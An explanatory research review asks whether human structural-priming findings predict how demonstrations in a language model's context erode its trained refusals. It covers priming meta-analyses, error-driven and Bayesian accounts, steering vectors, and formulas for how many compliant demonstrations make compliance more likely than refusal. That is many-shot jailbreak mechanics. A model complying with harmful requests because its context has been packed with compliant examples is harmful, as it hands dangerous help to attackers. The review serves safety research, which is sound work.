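# Does research on cumulative priming in people predict how context wears down a language model's trained refusals?

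## Priming in people and refusals in language models

Structural priming is people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have recently encountered, even with different words. Psycholinguists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly to learn how the mind represents grammar. Language models, the programs behind AI chat assistants, also become more likely to produce a sentence structure after encountering it. Developers train most chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, but some models stop refusing when their context contains enough examples of an assistant complying. Whether the two effects are alike is an open question. If they are, the measurements on people could help predict when models will stop refusing.

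### Structural priming

English has two common ways to describe an act of giving. A speaker can say that someone "gave the child the ball", the double-object form, or "gave the ball to the child", the prepositional form. The two mean nearly the same thing, and most speakers use both. Suppose a person hears "A dog brought a bone to a girl" and then describes a picture of someone handing a ball to a child. The person is now more likely to use the prepositional form, even though the verb and nouns are different. Researchers call the sentence about the dog the prime, and they measure its effect on the description of the picture, which they call the target.

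Kathryn Bock introduced the standard procedure in 1986, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on syntactic priming (another name for the same effect). Bock disguised the task as a memory test, so participants had no particular reason to think about grammar (Zhang, Bernolet and Hartsuiker, 2020, *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence*). Later experiments ruled out several simpler explanations by showing that priming remained when experimenters controlled for shared prepositions, intonation and sentence meaning.

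Researchers measure the effect by counting choices. Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, express it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. For a structure X, the size of the effect is

log [ p(X after an X prime) / (1 − p(X after an X prime)) ] − log [ p(X after the other prime) / (1 − p(X after the other prime)) ]

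If participants use the passive on 34% of trials after a passive prime and on 20% after an active one, the effect is log(0.34/0.66) − log(0.20/0.80), or 0.72, which means the odds of a passive roughly double.

The meta-analysis pooled 343 experimental conditions from 69 papers, the earliest by Bock and the latest from 2013. When prime and target had no important words in common, the average odds ratio was 1.67, which would raise the use of a structure from 50% to 63%. When they shared a key word or had closely related ones, the ratio was 3.26, which would raise it from 50% to 77%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between experiments gave similar ratios, 1.68 and 3.67. On the papers whose authors had supplied raw data, the first ratio fell from 1.68 to 1.46, but Mahowald and colleagues think the difference may be noise.

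The rise from 50% to 63% is the difference between using a prime of the opposite structure and using a prime of the same structure. It combines the effects of both primes, so the shift from no prime should be smaller. Some experiments also had a neutral condition, but the meta-analysis excluded it. An odds ratio also translates into fewer percentage points when the structure is rare. The same odds ratio of 1.67 would raise a structure that people use 5% of the time to only about 8%.

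### Word association and social priming

Psychologists use "priming" for at least two other effects. In word-association priming, or semantic priming, people recognise "cat" faster after "dog" than after "bus". Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, found the effect in data from 25,163 participants across 19 languages. An earlier project in English had found a gain of 23 to 25 milliseconds. The finding is solid, but participants in these experiments don't choose between two ways of saying something.

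Social priming is the much bolder claim that incidental exposure to an idea changes what people go on to do. In its most famous experiment, published by John Bargh and two colleagues in 1996, students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts the original effects at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, from two studies of 30 people each. In 2012, another team used a larger sample and automatic timing and found slowing only when the experimenters expected it. According to Scientific American's *What’s Next for Psychology’s Embattled Field of Social Priming*, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had believed in the research, warned its practitioners that "a train wreck" was approaching.

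Later research supports the warning. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of social priming experiments. Twelve of them (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 were among the 18 that involved an original author. The other 52, run by independent teams, had an average effect of practically zero. A broader meta-analysis from 2023 concluded that social priming is real, but the preregistered studies it included, which had committed to a plan in advance, found an average effect of only 0.02 standard deviations.

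This collapse has little bearing on structural priming, where the outcome is the form of the next sentence and many laboratories have found the effect. Mahowald and colleagues also examined the published p-values for signs of selective analysis and found no evidence of a major problem. Some recent papers on attacks against language models also borrow the word "priming".

### In-context learning

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text before it. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. The text it is given is its context, which in a chat includes the earlier turns and the current request. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour in response to its context, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given three English words, each with its French translation,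 will tend to translate a fourth. The change lasts only while the text that caused it remains in the context.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) describes structural priming in models as a simple form of in-context learning. The prime is the worked example, and the task is to produce another sentence with the same structure or to estimate its probability. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) takes the same position.

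Researchers can read a language model's probabilities directly, so they don't have to wait for it to choose a structure. Jumelet and colleagues took the log probability of a target sentence after a prime with the same structure and subtracted its log probability after a prime with the other structure. A positive result means the target was more likely after the matching prime. They tested models from 2019 to 2023, some of them trained as assistants, and found that priming was often uneven between the two structures. When prime and target shared no words, the effect was positive for both structures with "give" in only 26 to 38% of cases, whereas people usually show priming for both. Part of the imbalance comes from the measure, because the two target sentences begin with the same words and any gain for one there is a loss for the other. The imbalance shrank but did not disappear when the researchers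 scored only the words after the sentences diverge.

*Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) tested priming in the text that models write. It gave seven models a prime and then an opening to complete, such as "The student sent the". Without a prime, the models seldom produced either of the two sentence forms for giving. After a prime, they produced the matching form more often, especially when the new sentence included a person from the prime. An automatic classifier labelled the completions and agreed with human labels on 86 to 90% of the samples that the researchers checked. Structural priming therefore occurs in models, at least for this construction. All seven were base models, which have no training as assistants. The researchers chose them to keep that training from confounding the results, so the experiment included no model with trained refusals.

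### Trained refusals and erosion

A base model has learned to continue text of any kind, including harmful text. A trained refusal is a refusal of a harmful request that the model has learned through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining a harmful request. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers and adjust the weights to make the better answer more probable. This training makes the model very likely to refuse a harmful request rather than giving it a rule to look up, and the probability of refusal still depends on the rest of the context.

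Erosion is the fall in a model's refusal rate as its context changes while its weights stay fixed. The effect is limited to that context, and the model refuses as before when given the same request in a fresh one. Retraining can also remove refusals, but it changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) measures how examples in the context affect a model's refusals. Dai and Patel put between 4 and 128 demonstrations into the context, each an example exchange in which an assistant answers a request, and varied how many of the requests were harmful and how many were ordinary. The model then received one of 1,404 harmful test requests from three existing benchmarks. An automatic judge decided whether the reply was a refusal, and the compliance rate is the share of test requests that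 the model did not refuse. Useless or evasive replies count towards that share if they are not refusals, so it measures the loss of refusals and only indirectly any harm.

In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, the compliance rate generally rose as harmful demonstrations replaced ordinary ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, it stayed low throughout the same test.

Dai and Patel also analysed their results in log-odds. Comparisons with the figures for priming in people have to allow for the fact that, near 0% and 100%, small differences in percentage become large differences in log-odds. Mahowald and colleagues dropped 43 of their original 386 conditions for this reason, including any in which people used a structure less than 2% or more than 98% of the time. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests starts out in that excluded range, so a large change in log-odds can correspond to very few additional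 answers.

### Demonstrations and live conversations

Dai and Patel wrote their demonstrations into the context as earlier turns of a conversation. The models under test had not produced any of the answers in them. This resembles a laboratory priming study, because the experimenter controls the number, content and order of the examples.

In a live conversation, the model produces the earlier answers itself, so the number of compliant answers partly depends on the tendency under study. A model inclined to comply will accumulate compliant answers and will probably comply with the next request too, whether or not the earlier answers influenced it. Mild requests at the start would produce the same pattern. An early refusal also stays in the context, where it may make later refusals more likely. Separating these possibilities requires a controlled comparison, which a transcript alone does not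 provide.

Research on people has the same problem. Mahowald and colleagues excluded studies of free conversation, in which researchers measure only how well a speaker's use of a structure predicts its later use. They did include experiments in which participants had to say the prime aloud, and found no significant difference in the size of the effect. That gives mild support for generalising from demonstrations to live conversations. But those participants were repeating an experimenter's sentence, whereas a model in a live conversation has in some sense chosen its earlier answers.

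### The proposed correspondence

Jumelet et al. and Zhou et al. compare priming with in-context learning, but only for sentence structure. The table lists the quantities that would have to match for the comparison to extend to refusals.

| Structural priming in people | Refusals in language models |
|---|---|
| Prime | Demonstration |
| Structural preference: how often a person uses a form without a prime | Refusal tendency: how often a model refuses harmful requests without demonstrations |
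| Number of primes | Number of demonstrations |
| Sentences between prime and target | Turns between demonstration and test request |
| Verb that prime and target share | Topic or format that demonstration and test request share |

The last row is the loosest comparison because an experimenter can repeat or replace a verb without changing the rest of the sentence, whereas topics overlap by degrees. Format is also separate from topic. Dai and Patel found that some models copy the format of the demonstrations even while they refuse.

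Four findings about people are at issue:

- The effect grows as people meet a structure more often, which psycholinguists call cumulative priming.
- An unexpected prime shifts later choices more than an expected one, the inverse frequency effect.
- Priming weakens somewhat when other sentences intervene, but it can survive ten of them.
- A content word common to prime and target, usually the verb, strengthens priming (the lexical boost), though this extra gain fades within a few sentences.

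All four concern what makes priming larger or smaller, and the evidence on that is weaker than the evidence that priming exists. Mahowald and colleagues estimated that experiments on the basic effect had an 82% chance of detecting it, against 53% for experiments on what modifies it. Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd (2024), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, came to a similar conclusion about studies of children. The evidence for the lexical boost is much stronger than the 53% average suggests, since the boost was the clearest and most consistent influence on priming in the 2016 data. For the other three, a mismatch between people and models could sometimes reflect an unreliable estimate from the human studies.

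There are four main views of how far the likeness goes:

- Context teaches by error, so that each example changes the model's behaviour in proportion to how badly the model predicted it.
- Context is evidence about how the assistant behaves, which the model weighs against a prior, the probability it gave to that behaviour before it saw any examples.
- Context leaves residual activation, a short-lived extra availability of what the model has just processed, along with patterns for it to copy.
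- Refusing a request is too unlike choosing between two forms of a sentence for research on the one to predict much about the other.

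## The view that context teaches by error

In error-driven learning, a learner updates in proportion to the gap between what it predicted and what happened, so a surprising event changes it much more than an expected one. Psycholinguists have used this principle to explain structural priming, and some researchers think in-context learning follows it too. If so, the same rule could describe how an example's effect depends on how unexpected it is and how many examples came before it, for both sentence structures and refusals.

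### The Chang, Dell and Bock model

Chang, Dell and Bock (2006), in *Becoming syntactic*, explained priming with a small neural network that learns its grammar from scratch. The network has 40 units in its main hidden layer and learns an artificial language based on English. Its training material pairs sentences with messages, which represent who did what to whom. The model learns from a sentence in four steps:

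1. Before each word, it predicts which word will come next.
2. It compares the prediction with the actual word. The difference is the error.
3. It changes its weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.
4. It keeps the new weights when it processes the next sentence.

If the model has seen "give" mostly in the double-object form, it predicts a recipient after "gave". The word "book" in "The man gave the book to the woman" therefore produces an error. The model adjusts its weights in response, which makes the prepositional form more likely in later sentences, including those with other verbs. The effect carries over to other verbs because the part of the network that orders words is largely separate from the part that represents their meaning.

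To simulate a priming experiment, the researchers presented a prime to the trained model with learning still switched on. They then gave the model a message it could express in either of two structures, and it used the prime's structure more often. On this account, the prime is one more training sentence and adults never stop learning their language, so priming needs no special mechanism.

The model reproduces several findings about people. Chang and Fitz (2014) report in *Computational Models of Sentence Production* that its priming was equally strong with no intervening sentences and with ten, as Bock and Griffin found in people in 2000. As in people, sentences that only resemble passives, such as "The 747 was landing by the control tower", primed passives as strongly as real passives did. Chang (2025) reports in *Syntactic Priming* that patients with amnesia who have impaired memory for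 the prime sentences still show priming, which makes sense if the prime leaves a small change in the language system rather than a memory of the sentence.

Chang and colleagues gave their model a low learning rate, so each weight change was small. This lets the model learn how often each verb occurs in each structure, but it rules out very large priming effects. The model showed no lexical boost, which is the increase in priming when prime and target share a word. In one experiment on people, the priming effect with a shared word was 73%. A learning rate high enough to produce an effect that large could let a few sentences eliminate a structure from the language. The researchers therefore attributed the lexical boost to a separate, short-lived mechanism, so even the leading error-driven account uses error to explain only part of priming.

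### The inverse frequency effect in people

Lasting priming suggests learning, but it doesn't show that the amount learned depends on error. The inverse frequency effect is more direct evidence that it does, because the main rival explanation doesn't predict it.

That rival is residual activation, which Chang and Fitz illustrate with a prime that raises the activation of the prepositional form from 0.2 to 0.3. If the double-object form stands at 0.25, the speaker now chooses the prepositional form. In the standard version, the prime adds the same 0.1 whether its verb usually or rarely takes that form, because the mechanism doesn't compare the sentence with an expectation. Error-driven learning includes that comparison, so it predicts a larger effect when the verb rarely takes the structure.

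Bernolet and Hartsuiker (2010), in *Does Verb Bias Modulate Syntactic Priming?*, tested this prediction with Dutch speakers. They first measured each verb's preference by asking people to describe pictures. In the priming experiment, double-object primes had a stronger effect when their verb preferred the prepositional form. Jaeger and Snider (2013), in *Alignment as a consequence of expectation adaptation*, found that priming depended on how unexpected the prime was, given both the speaker's earlier experience of the language and recent sentences. If expectations adjust during an experiment, the tenth prime of a kind is less surprising than the first and should add less to cumulative priming.

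A surprising structure is often also a rare one, so researchers have to separate surprise from overall frequency. Fazekas, Jessop and colleagues (2020), in *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?*, did this with 72 children aged five and six and 72 adults, using sentences about giving. One group heard double-object sentences only with verbs that usually take the prepositional form, which made them surprising, and heard prepositional sentences with verbs that suit them. The other group heard the reverse. In a later phase without primes, participants had shifted towards the form they had heard in surprising sentences. Simple repetition can't explain this, because everyone had heard the two forms equally often. For the children alone, the shift was significant only after the researchers excluded those who had performed at ceiling before the priming began. Surprise had a reliable immediate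 effect only in adults.

*Indexing prediction error during syntactic priming via pupillometry* describes an attempt to measure prediction error from pupil responses. People's pupils responded more to passives, the less expected structure, and the size of the response predicted priming. However, the response depended only weakly on how expectations changed during the experiment, which is the part that matters most for a learning account.

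*Prime Surprisal as a Tool for Assessing Error-Based Learning Theories* (Fazekas, Sala and Pine, 2024) collected 24 studies of whether a mismatch between verb and structure increases priming. Ten found a significant effect, six were inconclusive and eight found no sign of it. The positive results came mostly from sentences about giving. None of the three studies of active and passive sentences found a significant effect overall, but that may be because "was" usually reveals a passive before the listener reaches the verb, so the verb cannot create a false expectation. Most of the studies also seem to have been too small to detect the effect reliably. The inverse frequency effect is probably real for sentences about giving, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for priming itself.

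Greater adaptation after a less expected event counts against the standard form of residual activation. But even if the effect were well established, it would not prove that people learn by error. *Rational Adaptation in Lexical Prediction* points out that Bayesian models also predict it.

### The update rule on two scales

Two toy calculations show what error-driven learning implies for a series of examples. Let p be the probability that the learner gives to a structure before meeting it, and let r be the learning rate. If the structure then occurs, the error is 1 − p. The simplest rule adds a fixed share of the error to the probability:

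new p = p + r(1 − p)

With r = 0.1, one example raises p from 0.02 to 0.118, but from 0.80 only to 0.82. This larger gain from the less expected example is the inverse frequency effect. When the examples repeat, each adds less than the one before. If p starts at 0.02, it passes 0.5 at the seventh example.

The second rule applies the same error to the log-odds, z:

new z = z + r(1 − p)

This is closer to how neural networks learn. The slope of log p with respect to the log-odds z is 1 − p, which is the error, so a training step that makes an outcome more probable changes z in proportion to the error. The table starts from z = −5, with r = 0.5.

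| Examples so far | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −4.50 | 1.1% |
| 4 | −3.03 | 4.6% |
| 8 | −1.23 | 22.7% |
| 10 | −0.49 | 38.0% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 52.3% |

The probability passes one half at the twelfth example. On the log-odds scale, each example again adds less than the one before, from 0.50 for the first to 0.27 for the twelfth. In percentage points, though, the first adds only 0.4 and the tenth almost 8. Someone who looked only at percentages could wrongly conclude that the learner ignored the early examples and then suddenly changed.

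The two rules also differ in which outcomes are easiest to shift. Under the first, the rarest outcome gains the most percentage points, while under the second, the gain is roughly r × p(1 − p)², which is largest when p is one third. Whether a test finds the inverse frequency effect can therefore depend on the scale it uses.

The starting point and learning rate are arbitrary, but r = 0.5 is plausible for people. At that rate, if a person uses two structures equally often, one prime of either kind shifts the log-odds by 0.25 towards its own structure. The effects of the two primes therefore differ by 0.5, an odds ratio of 1.65, which is close to the average of 1.67 that Mahowald and colleagues found for primes without shared words. A language model may not have a similar rate, and the rate may not stay the same over a long series of primes.

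Both calculations also simplify by using the same probability for the error and the outcome. In a real priming experiment, the error depends on how expected the prime's structure was with its verb, and the outcome is which structure the person chooses for a different sentence.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Chang, Dell and Bock's model learns from a prime by changing its weights. A language model learns in a similar way during training, but in-context learning leaves its weights unchanged. Context could therefore teach a language model by error only if processing the context had the same effect as a weight change.

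Two papers argued in 2023 that context can teach a model by error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can with suitable weights treat the examples in its context just as if it had trained on them by gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai and colleagues described a mathematical correspondence between gradient descent and attention, the operation with which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its context.

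A simple case shows how the correspondence works. Suppose a model predicts y from x by multiplying x by its weights, W. It then takes one step of gradient descent on a set of examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. For a new input x, the updated model gives

Wx + r × the sum over all examples of (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

The first term is the prediction the model would have made without retraining. The second adds up the examples' errors, yᵢ − Wxᵢ, each weighted by how similar that example's input is to the new one. A simplified form of attention computes the same kind of sum. It compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up values associated with the earlier items, giving more weight to closer matches. If those values are the errors, the output is the same as after retraining, although the weights haven't changed.

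In this one-step version, every error is relative to the model's original prediction, so the tenth of ten identical examples adds as much as the first. Diminishing returns require several steps, which successive layers of a network could in principle provide. "In-context learning is gradient descent" therefore doesn't determine how an effect grows with the number of examples.

Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these demonstrations have little bearing on real language models. The demonstrations rest on the assumption that training directly rewards learning from context, whereas real models learn to predict ordinary text and acquire in-context learning along the way. Shen and colleagues also found inconsistencies between in-context learning and gradient descent in real models, but left open whether the two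 are equivalent.

The objection is a good one, since a proof that transformers can carry out gradient descent doesn't show that ordinary training leads them to do so. But gradient descent is only one kind of error-driven learning. A model could respond more strongly to surprising examples without using gradient descent, and researchers can test its behaviour for that stronger response.

### The inverse frequency effect in language models

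In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) tested whether in-context learning is error-driven. They reasoned that if only error-driven learning produces the inverse frequency effect in people, then finding the effect in a model's in-context learning is evidence that this learning also uses an error signal. Jumelet and colleagues had already reported the effect in language models, but mainly to compare the models' priming with people's.

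The experiment used the two English forms for giving, the prepositional and the double-object, with 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of prime and target. No prime shared a content word with its target. In a second set of the same size, the researchers replaced each recipient with a pronoun, such as "him" for "a guy", because pronouns are the most common recipients in real double-object sentences. For each model, they measured how strongly each verb was biased toward the prepositional form. They then measured the model's bias toward that form in the target sentences after primes with each verb.

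The inverse frequency effect predicts a downward slope for both kinds of prime. As the prime verb's preference for the prepositional form increases, the model's preference for that form in the target should weaken. A double-object prime becomes more surprising, so it should push the model further away from the prepositional form. A prepositional prime becomes less surprising, so it should push the model less strongly towards that form.

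The researchers first checked the method on a model that certainly learned from error. They trained GPT-2 small on one prime at a time, updating its weights, and then tested it on the targets. Both slopes were negative, but only the slope for double-object primes was clearly different from zero. For the main experiment, they kept the weights fixed and placed the prime before the target. All seven models showed ordinary priming. The table gives the slopes for sentences with pronouns, and bold marks those whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

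| Model | After double-object primes | After prepositional primes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.007 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.026 | −0.013 |
| GPT-2 large | −0.037 | 0.011 |
| Llama 2 7B | **−0.086** | −0.020 |
| Llama 2 7B-chat | **−0.095** | −0.012 |
| Llama 2 13B | **−0.099** | **−0.059** |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | **−0.078** | **−0.078** |

A slope of −0.086 means that the preference for the prepositional form would fall by 8.6 percentage points between a verb that never takes it and a verb that always does. In the same model, Llama 2 7B, the basic priming effect was about 16 points for a verb that never takes the form. So surprise made a substantial difference, but only between verbs at opposite ends of the range.

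Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, and more so in larger models. The contrast between GPT-2 and the others supports this, and only the two largest models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3, clearly show the effect after both kinds of prime. But the slopes do not steepen steadily with size. After double-object primes, GPT-3's slope is shallower than any Llama 2 model's. The three families also differ in their training data, so size may not be the only cause. Without pronouns, the slopes for the larger models are negative, but every confidence interval includes zero. The researchers suggest that models learn better from the kinds of sentence that were more common in their training data, but did not test this directly.

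The comparison relevant to refusals is between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B-chat, a version further trained as an assistant. Their slopes were almost the same, so the further training evidently did not remove the effect of surprise on sentence structure. It could still have changed how the model responds to examples of an assistant complying, which the experiment did not include.

The conclusion also depends on Zhou and colleagues' stated assumption that only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect. If Bayesian updating can produce it too, their results show that models are sensitive to surprise but not which mechanism makes them so.

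### An error signal inside the model

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues looked for the error signal itself using steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a model's internal activity as it processes one context and then add to its activity in another. If adding a vector extracted from a set of primes makes the model favour the primes' structure when no primes are present, the vector must carry at least part of what the model picked up from them.

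The researchers extracted 2,200 vectors from Llama 2 13B, covering the same 22 verbs in both structures. From layer 15 of 40 onward, the vectors produced ordinary priming but not the inverse frequency effect. Instead, a vector from prepositional primes had a stronger effect when the verb already preferred that form. Two smaller Llama 3 models gave similar results.

The vectors nevertheless contained something like an error signal. The researchers defined the error as the difference between the verb's preference and the structure that actually occurred, and used a simple statistical model to estimate it from the vectors. For verbs that the statistical model had not seen, its estimates correlated with the true values at up to 0.91. When the researchers edited the vectors to change this quantity, the language model's choices shifted as error-driven learning predicts. However, the error information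 did not affect the language model's behaviour when the researchers added the vectors unchanged.

This supports the error-driven view less strongly than the correlation suggests. The structure of the prime determines whether the error is positive or negative, so a vector that recorded only the structure would be enough to estimate the error fairly well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that structure partly dominates their measure. They also took vectors only at the target verb, and the error may have its effect elsewhere.

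They suggest that steering vectors capture something like residual activation, while the error-driven part of priming works more like a temporary change of weights. Dherin and colleagues (2025) divide the effect of context in a similar way in *Learning Without Training*. If this division is right, the first two views each describe part of what happens, much as psycholinguists already combine learning with a short-lived mechanism to explain the lexical boost. But no one has yet shown that something like a temporary weight change contributes to priming.

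### Predictions for refusals

To apply the error-driven view to refusals, let p be the probability that a model gives to a compliant answer before it reads the one in the demonstration. Demonstrations with ordinary requests should then have little effect, because p is already high for them. In the toy rule with r = 0.5, a compliant answer with p = 0.99 adds 0.005 to the log-odds of compliance, while one with p = 0.01 adds 0.495. This fits Dai and Patel's finding that compliance generally rose in three models as harmful demonstrations replaced ordinary ones. But harmful demonstrations also resemble the test requests more closely, so a test of the error-driven view has to vary how surprising the answers are while holding their topic constant.

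As the number of examples grows, the compliance rate should stay near zero at first, rise quickly and then level off, while the log-odds of compliance should rise fastest at the beginning. The first examples could therefore have an effect even if the compliance rate barely changes.

If safety training only makes compliance less likely at the outset, it should delay erosion more than prevent it. In the toy rule, a model that starts at z = −10 instead of −5 is about 150 times less likely to comply at first, but its probability of complying passes one half after 22 examples rather than 12. The extra surprise barely changes how much each example adds to the log-odds, because no example can add more than r. A model whose refusals hold throughout, as GPT-OSS-20B's did in Dai and Patel's test, would need an extremely low starting point or a much lower learning rate for this behaviour. Nothing in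 the rule implies the lower rate, so the view would need a further assumption about what safety training changes.

The same rule applies to refusals within the context. A refusal should have almost no effect at the start, when it is already the likely response, but a large effect after many compliant answers. If the probability of compliance has reached 90%, one refusal lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0.45, while another compliant answer raises them by only 0.05. A single late refusal should therefore cancel the effect of about nine further compliant answers.

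## The view that context is evidence about how the assistant behaves

On the evidence view, each example gives the model information about the text it is continuing, whereas on the error-driven view it changes the model a little, as a training step would. Language models learn from text by many kinds of writer, and they predict the next word better if they can infer which kind of text they are continuing. In a chat, that includes what kind of assistant is answering. An assistant that has just answered several harmful requests is probably not one that refuses them, and enough such examples could outweigh a strong prior in favour of refusing.

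### Inferring the kind of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this idea out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to explain in-context learning this way. Their example is a context with the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Biographies in its training text often give a nationality after a name, and the two complete sentences show that this pattern applies here. The context only has to pick out this already learned pattern from others, such as a name followed by an occupation.

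In the theory, each training document has a hidden concept that determines what tends to follow what. To predict well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, each weighted by its probability given the context:

p(next word | context) = sum over concepts of p(next word | concept, context) × p(concept | context)

Every example makes some concepts more probable and others less. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, if each example gives enough information about the concept. That information has to outweigh the misleading signals where one example ends and the next begins. In a prompt that lists people and their nationalities, for instance, one person's nationality is followed directly by another person's name, which rarely happens in a real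 biography.

They tested the theory on small networks that had learned an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the length of the examples and with their number, up to 64. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the test examples followed concepts absent from training. In this setting, context could only select behaviours the network had already learned.

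If the same holds for chat assistants, refusals erode because the context selects among kinds of assistant the model has already learned. Unless safety training removes the concept of a compliant assistant altogether, giving it a prior probability of exactly zero, enough demonstrations could make it probable again.

Some psycholinguists explain priming in people similarly. Speakers differ in how often they use the passive or the prepositional form, so a listener can predict a speaker better by adjusting to that speaker's habits. Jaeger and Snider's finding that priming depends on both long experience and recent sentences fits this account, with long experience as the prior and recent sentences as the evidence. Priming would then accumulate because each sentence adds evidence about how people are speaking in the current conversation.

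The account does not fully explain people's behaviour, since knowing that someone else favours the passive is no obvious reason to use it oneself. This problem is much smaller for language models. A model generates text from its own predictions, so anything that makes a compliant answer more predictable also makes the model more likely to write one.

### A formula for accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the evidence view into a formula with numerical predictions. It starts from Bayes' rule, which takes a simple form in log-odds. For two types of assistant, one that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses them, the rule is

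log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + log [ p(examples | complying type) / p(examples | refusing type) ]

Suppose the complying type answers 80% of harmful requests and the refusing type answers 1%. An answered harmful request is then 80 times as likely to come from the complying type, so it adds log 80, or 4.4, to the log-odds that the assistant is that type. An answered ordinary request adds nothing if both types would answer it 99% of the time. The evidence view therefore fits the rise in compliance that Dai and Patel found in three models, as does the error-driven view.

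If the examples were independent, each would add the same amount, and two of them would nearly cancel a prior of −9. Earlier experiments had found that later examples add less than earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues built in a discount. They let the contribution of the nth example shrink in proportion to 1/nᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. The sum of N such contributions is roughly proportional to N^(1−a), which gives

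log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + gN^(1−a)

Here b is the prior log-odds and g is the strength of the evidence. Arora and colleagues had earlier proposed a related Bayesian scaling law.

Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from the observed behaviour of models. It does not come from Bayes' rule, and the Bayesian argument would work equally well without it. One could defend the discount on the grounds that examples in the same context are not independent. If one author wrote them all, the fiftieth adds little evidence to the first forty-nine.

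The formula also covers steering vectors. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence. Steering with strength m should then shift the log-odds by the same amount however many examples the context contains:

log-odds = b + gN^(1−a) + sm

where s is the effect of one unit of steering.

### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the assistant-trained versions of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used five sets of questions about personas that the models seldom adopt by default: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest,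 so a model can't adopt the persona just by repeating one word.

Each context contained between 0 and 128 questions with answers that matched the persona. For each of 25 numbers of examples, the researchers drew 100 random series, each with a new test question, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model. They repeated this at 29 steering strengths. This gave them 725 averages for each model and persona, to which they fitted the four quantities b, g, a and s.

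As the number of examples grew, the probability of a matching answer stayed low, then rose quickly and levelled off. Steering moved this curve to the left or right. To check the fit, the researchers repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted their results from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions and results correlated at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted the crossover point, the number of examples at which the matching answer becomes the more likely one. Predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

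The same formula worked for Llama-3.1-70B, again with a correlation of 0.98, although this larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples. It also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, on a task where the examples gave financial news the wrong labels, such as "negative" for a positive sentence. Models needed substantially more examples for this task. The evidence view predicts this if such a labeling scheme is rare in ordinary text and so has a low prior.

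The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that steering and examples combine as the formula predicts, but weaker evidence that someone could observe a model at 8 examples and predict its behaviour at 128. The researchers held out some steering strengths, but they had already fitted the formula to every number of examples up to 128. Many of the averages also lie close to 0 or 1, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. And the formula describes the average over 100 contexts, so a single context can depart from it.

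For refusals, the main limitation is that the experiment measured yes-or-no answers about whether the models would say something. They could agree with a narcissistic statement without helping anyone do harm, and refusal was not one of the two answers the researchers scored. Safety training does make these personas less likely, so the experiment has some relevance to erosion. But the probability of complying with a harmful request may have a different prior, a different rate of evidence or a differently shaped curve.

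### The crossover point

The formula makes the crossover easy to calculate. A behaviour becomes more likely than not when its log-odds pass zero. Without steering, that happens at

N* = (−b/g)^(1/(1−a))

With g = 1 and a = 0.5, the exponent is 2. A prior of b = −5 then gives 25 examples (5²), and b = −10 gives 100 (10²). The table shows both cases.

| Examples | Log-odds, b = −5 | Probability | Log-odds, b = −10 | Probability |
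|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | −10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | −1 | 27% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% | −5 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 3 | 95% | −2 | 12% |
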